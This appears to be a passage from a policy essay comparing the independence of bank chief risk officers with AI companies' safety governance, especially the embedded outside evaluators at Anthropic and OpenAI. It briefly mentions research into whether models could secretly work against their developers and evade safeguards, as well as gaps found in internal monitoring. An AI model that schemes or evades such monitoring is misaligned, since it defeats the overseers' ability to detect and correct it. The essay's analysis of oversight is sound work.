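This measure is the average loss on roughly the twelve worst of about 250 trading days in a year, and it was 4.7% for a typical company. Although it counts only shareholders' losses, it suits a comparison with AI better than average profit does, because a risk leader's main purpose is to prevent rare and very large losses.

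Companies that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score one year had lower tail risk the next.

That does not prove that the risk officers prevented the losses. A cautious bank may both avoid dangerous loans and pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation in how banks responded to the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Banks with an appetite for risk seem to have kept it after the crisis.

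Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the effect of a strong risk function from that of a cautious culture by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in culture between companies. Stronger risk functions were still linked to lower tail risk. However, a company could become more cautious in one year and therefore both promote its risk officer and cut its lending. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli accept that the two effects are very difficult to tell apart.

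The evidence is also less consistent without adjusting for size and other differences between companies. Companies that scored above the median had significantly lower tail risk on average, but the correlation between a company's score and its tail risk the next year was too weak to rule out chance. Adjusting for size makes sense because large companies tend to have both more elaborate risk departments and riskier businesses, but the strength of the result then depends partly on getting the adjustment right.

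Lehman was not in the sample because it was an investment bank. It might have scored well on some components of the index, since it had a chief risk officer with a large staff. But an index built from company filings would not have shown that the Executive Committee raised its own risk limit. Pay helps distinguish a powerful risk officer from one with little power, but only roughly.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) looked more directly at authority by recording whether a bank's risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive. During the crisis, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity, which mostly meant smaller losses. More familiar features of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, were either largely unrelated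 to performance or negatively related to it.

This fits what happened at HBOS and Lehman, where executives could filter or overrule a warning. When the risk officer reports directly to the board, directors can hear such warnings first-hand. But banks chose their own reporting lines, and a board that wants to hear from its risk officer is probably more careful in other ways. A single crisis also tests each bank's arrangements only once, and a bank with a weak risk officer may have avoided the worst loans by luck.

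Neither study recorded whether the risk officer came from inside the bank, and no published study appears to have compared banks' losses under internal and external appointments. Researchers could do so fairly easily with Ellul and Yerramilli's approach, by adding each officer's previous employer to the index data and looking at losses in the years after a change of officer. The hard part, as with security chiefs, would be that a bank that hires an outsider may already know it is in trouble.

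### What banking rules require

Regulators have mostly tried to protect the risk officer's position. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where banking regulators from around the world agree on common standards, published its *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* in 2015. National regulators use these principles, which are not legally binding, when they write and enforce their own rules.

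The principles call for a chief risk officer with enough seniority, staff and access to information to challenge the business. The officer should have no responsibility for any activity that earns revenue, and should not also be the chief financial officer, the chief operating officer or the head of audit. The officer should report to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet the directors without other executives present.

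The board or its risk committee should approve the chief risk officer's appointment and dismissal. If the officer loses the post, the bank should say so publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator. Under European Union law, a bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role.

These rules would have helped Moore more than Antoncic. HBOS would have had to explain Moore's removal to the regulator at the time, and his reporting line to the finance chief would have been harder to defend. Lehman did announce Antoncic's change of role, and the new policy post gave it an acceptable explanation. O'Meara gave up his job as finance chief when he took over risk, so the ban on holding both posts would not have stopped him. A waiting period of a few years might have, but it would also exclude some of the people who know a bank best.

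The rules don't specify whether banks should promote an insider or hire an outsider as chief risk officer. The closest to a rule on background is the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, which requires the chief risk officer of a very large American bank to have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. Someone who had only worked in sales would not qualify, but someone with the right experience could come from the same bank or a competitor.

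### What AI rules require

AI companies face fewer requirements than banks. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, imposes its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power.

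| | Basel principles | EU code | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A named risk leader | Yes, at large banks | At least one senior executive | No, but the company must describe its internal governance |
| Separate from the business | Yes | Yes, from research and product development | No |
| Direct access to the board | Yes, including private meetings | A board committee or independent body must oversee risk | Directors receive summaries of staff reports |
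| Protection on removal | Board approval and public disclosure | No retaliation for raising concerns with the authorities | No retaliation for reporting serious dangers |
| Where the leader must come from | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The code makes executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks they create. At least one other senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor that work, and must not be in charge of the research or products that might cause the harm. The code also asks companies to give risk staff enough money, computing power, information and independence.

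Anthropic's Jared Kaplan would be an awkward choice for this second role if he is still both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic may have given the role to another executive, since the code does not require his title. OpenAI raises a similar concern because its safety leaders report to research executives. Neither company has made it easy for the public to see who fills the role.

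California's law, by contrast, lets companies arrange their risk function as they like but requires them to publish a framework and follow it. Its strongest protection for individuals covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not use a contract to stop these employees from telling the authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

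A law like this might have made Moore's case easier to win, and it would have limited any agreement to keep quiet. It would probably do less for someone in Antoncic's position. A company can offer a troublesome risk leader a respectable new job at the same salary, and the leader would then have to argue that a sideways move was a punishment. Many would rather take the job. A court could also take years to decide, and the company would have released several more models by then.

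A requirement for board approval would apply before a company removed or reassigned its risk leader, and it would not depend on that person being willing to sue. If a rule like Basel's had covered his post, OpenAI could not have moved its first head of preparedness so quietly. The company would have had to persuade its directors first and tell the public afterwards. It could still have moved him, and should have been able to if he wanted to work on AI reasoning.

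Regulators could also require experience managing risk in the same industry, as the Federal Reserve does for banks. Banks can choose from thousands of candidates at other banks, but a similar rule for frontier AI would leave very few. It would exclude a sales executive, but also someone who had spent twenty years stopping unsafe reactors from starting up. To let companies appoint the latter, the rule would also have to accept experience from other dangerous industries.

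## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A bank pays its own chief risk officer, however well the rules protect the post. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies but are employed by other organisations. They might gain an insider's familiarity with the company without depending on it for pay or promotion. How far they achieve this depends on the terms they work under, which differ greatly between the two companies.

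### What METR gets at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. A month later the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. Anthropic wanted to account publicly for its decisions but could not publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore shows the information to the evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

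Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

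Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face breach became public. The agreements OpenAI announced in November are more modest, and each of the four organisations has its own task.

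- Apollo Research studies whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
- Transluce reviews the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training.

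Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that might sell itself to OpenAI is not an ideal judge of OpenAI, though its work may still make the models safer.

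The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of the OpenAI pilots.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
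| Contact with staff | Encouraged | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before others talk | None announced |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they affected its conclusions |

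In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thought only two of the four organisations could really talk to employees, who in her experience tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

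Apollo can also publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a test, for instance, Apollo could check the test records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company considerable control over testimony that no document supports. An employee outside the approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo unless OpenAI hears about it first, so Apollo is unlikely to receive the sort of private warning that Ilya Sutskever gave OpenAI's outside directors in 2023.

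Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about some of the models that matter most. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. The committee can delay a launch, so in this respect OpenAI's pilot gives evaluators a clearer way to get a warning to someone who can act on it.

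### Pay, delay and the next contract

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI supplies it with computing power, devices and desks. METR also took no money from Anthropic for its first large assessment there. METR can afford to refuse payment because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will write its first report while hoping for broader access from the company it is judging. It has promised to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make any pressure harder to hide.

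OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. A short delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that someone could exploit before the company fixes it, but with a long delay, the report could come out after the model has been released.

The first dispute over access came less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called Apollo's right to explain such limits essential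 to the agreement. Without that right, the public might have taken an inconclusive report as reassurance.

Companies have good reasons for some caution, because an outside organisation with access to a frontier company is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public AI models in March and searched its systems for weaknesses in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. This risk is a reason to have evaluators work on the company's machines in its offices, but a much weaker reason to stop them from interviewing a willing engineer.

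### A finding that few people can check

On 5 November, METR published the results of its first large assessment at Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

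That estimate bears on Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, just short of doubling. If the pace has tripled, the same share gives 2.6 times. The comparison is rough because METR and Anthropic's policy define progress differently, but whether AI meets the threshold depends heavily on which end of METR's range is right.

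In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it announced in October limit redactions to narrow categories. METR had started the work in August, which may explain the difference. METR's later reports should show whether the narrower terms make more of the evidence public.

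Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists need to trust only their honesty and not their judgement. Companies could then copy each other's methods, outside scientists could join the debate, and readers could tell a careful evaluator from one who is too friendly to the company. She doubted that "auditing" was the right word yet, because companies make few safety claims precise enough to check. In her view, evaluators have to do original research, which is worth less if nobody else can examine it.

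A British parliamentary committee soon ran into the same problem. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify but called the information highly commercially sensitive. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but that the company could still show it to the committee in confidence. He gave Anthropic until 11 December.

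METR nevertheless disagreed publicly with Anthropic while its staff were still guests at the company. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. However, the review came out almost four months after the date it concerned, a long time when a company may release several models in a year.

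### Employees who talk to outsiders

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over their handling of confidential information. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face breach.

In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. By their account, OpenAI was still writing its rules during the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models monitorable. He said board members and senior executives knew of this, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through her access to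 an executive's account. She had asked the company to remove that access, and she told the executive about the email within minutes.

OpenAI may have evidence that the letter leaves out, and any company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But an employee who read only the letter would conclude that helping an evaluator without written permission is risky. In a Fortune opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) took the dismissals as a sign that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he mostly hears the employees' side.

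The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify restricting evaluators. Apollo's terms in November partly clarified the rules and partly restricted evaluators. Employees on the approved list now know that they can speak, but OpenAI will hear about it first if anyone else wants to.

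### How much a second reviewer adds

Even an evaluator with excellent access adds little if they overlook the same problems as the company's own staff. Suppose the company's reviewers and the outside evaluators each catch 40% of serious problems. If their misses are statistically independent, both groups miss 36% of the problems (0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch 64%. If they miss exactly the same problems, together they catch only 40%.

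Most real cases probably lie somewhere between. For two reviewers who each catch 40%:

*chance that both miss = 0.36 + 0.24 × r*

Here *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The figures in the table are invented, like those in the earlier three-factor example.

| Outside evaluator | Catches alone | Correlation with the company's misses | Caught by at least one |
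| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same blind spots | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| Partly different blind spots | 40% | 0.5 | 52% |
| Unrelated blind spots | 40% | 0 | 64% |
| Less skilled, unrelated blind spots | 25% | 0 | 55% |

The last evaluator is much worse at the job than the second but adds slightly more. This is a reason to include some people from outside the AI field, such as the aviation and nuclear specialists whose absence David Robinson felt at OpenAI. But someone who cannot read a training record may catch almost nothing.

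Outside evaluators are likely to miss some of the same problems as company staff. The company largely decides which files and employees an evaluator sees. METR also used free access to Anthropic's models in its assessment, mostly to analyse data, and a model that failed to detect a problem for Anthropic's staff could fail to detect it for METR too. Evaluators and company staff also often have similar backgrounds. Balesni helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic.

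The overlap is incomplete, since a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October. But the published terms don't give embedded evaluators the power to stop a model.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they work for a public authority that can order it to change its practices. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke at will any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many ties to the company.

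The objection about staff looks strong for the first assessment. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours, roughly a sixth of what a large audit firm spends on a typical client. But they were studying one question, and six people working full-time for a year would put in roughly 11,000 hours.

Personal ties are harder to fix. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports cover family and housemates, but friendship is harder to ban, especially in a field where most of the experts know each other.

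Bank examiners also show that legal power does not prevent deference. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Staff told him that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and less firm in following up. One employee reported seeing this happen within three weeks of starting the job. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that a four-month pilot is long enough for evaluators to become too deferential.

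Beim found that the New York Fed's own culture was partly to blame, because employees were afraid to contradict their bosses. An examiner's warning could therefore weaken before it reached the bank. The same could happen at METR or Apollo, where a manager who wants another agreement with an AI company might soften what the evaluators working there have written.

METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings the law generally keeps confidential. Other researchers can read METR's reports and object if they seem too favorable to the company, though redactions limit what they can check.

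Nuclear regulation is a closer model for the access that Amodei and Altman promised. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and federal rules require operators to give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. The commission has long limited inspectors to seven years at one plant to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect.

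A seven-year limit would be far too long here, since Anthropic itself is younger than that. The five-year limit on audit partners is not much more help, because regulators and courts also watch auditors. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could swap some of its staff between them every year or so. Each company would get a fresh look from someone who already knew the field, and the evaluators could see which of one company's habits the other had avoided. But the companies would worry about their secrets. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a long cooling-off period would rule out such a swap. Swapping staff would also do nothing to reduce evaluators' loyalty to the field as a whole.

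### Making evaluators compulsory

Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside frontier companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would also require risk assessments and outside testing. The legislation would let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

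The most obvious weakness of the present arrangements is that a company can end them or let them lapse after a bad report. A legal requirement would remove that weakness. Giving someone outside the company the power to block training would also help, because they could act on what the evaluators found. Anthropic would benefit from such a law in one way, because it already gives METR broad access and its competitors would have to catch up. That is no reason to reject the idea, and a company that accepts more scrutiny than its competitors can fairly complain if they can avoid it.

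A company that must have evaluators but can choose them has a reason to prefer agreeable ones. A regulator could assign them instead, as bank regulators do with examiners, but it would need many more qualified people than METR and Apollo now employ. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. If the law required evaluators before enough qualified ones existed, companies could comply by using people who did not know what to look for.

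The law would also need rules on redactions, or compulsory evaluators could produce reports as hard to check as the one Byrne asked for. It could let companies keep trade secrets out of the public version but require them to give a regulator the full text. It could also give every employee the right to speak to an evaluator without telling the company first. Workers at American nuclear plants can already take a safety concern directly to the resident inspector.
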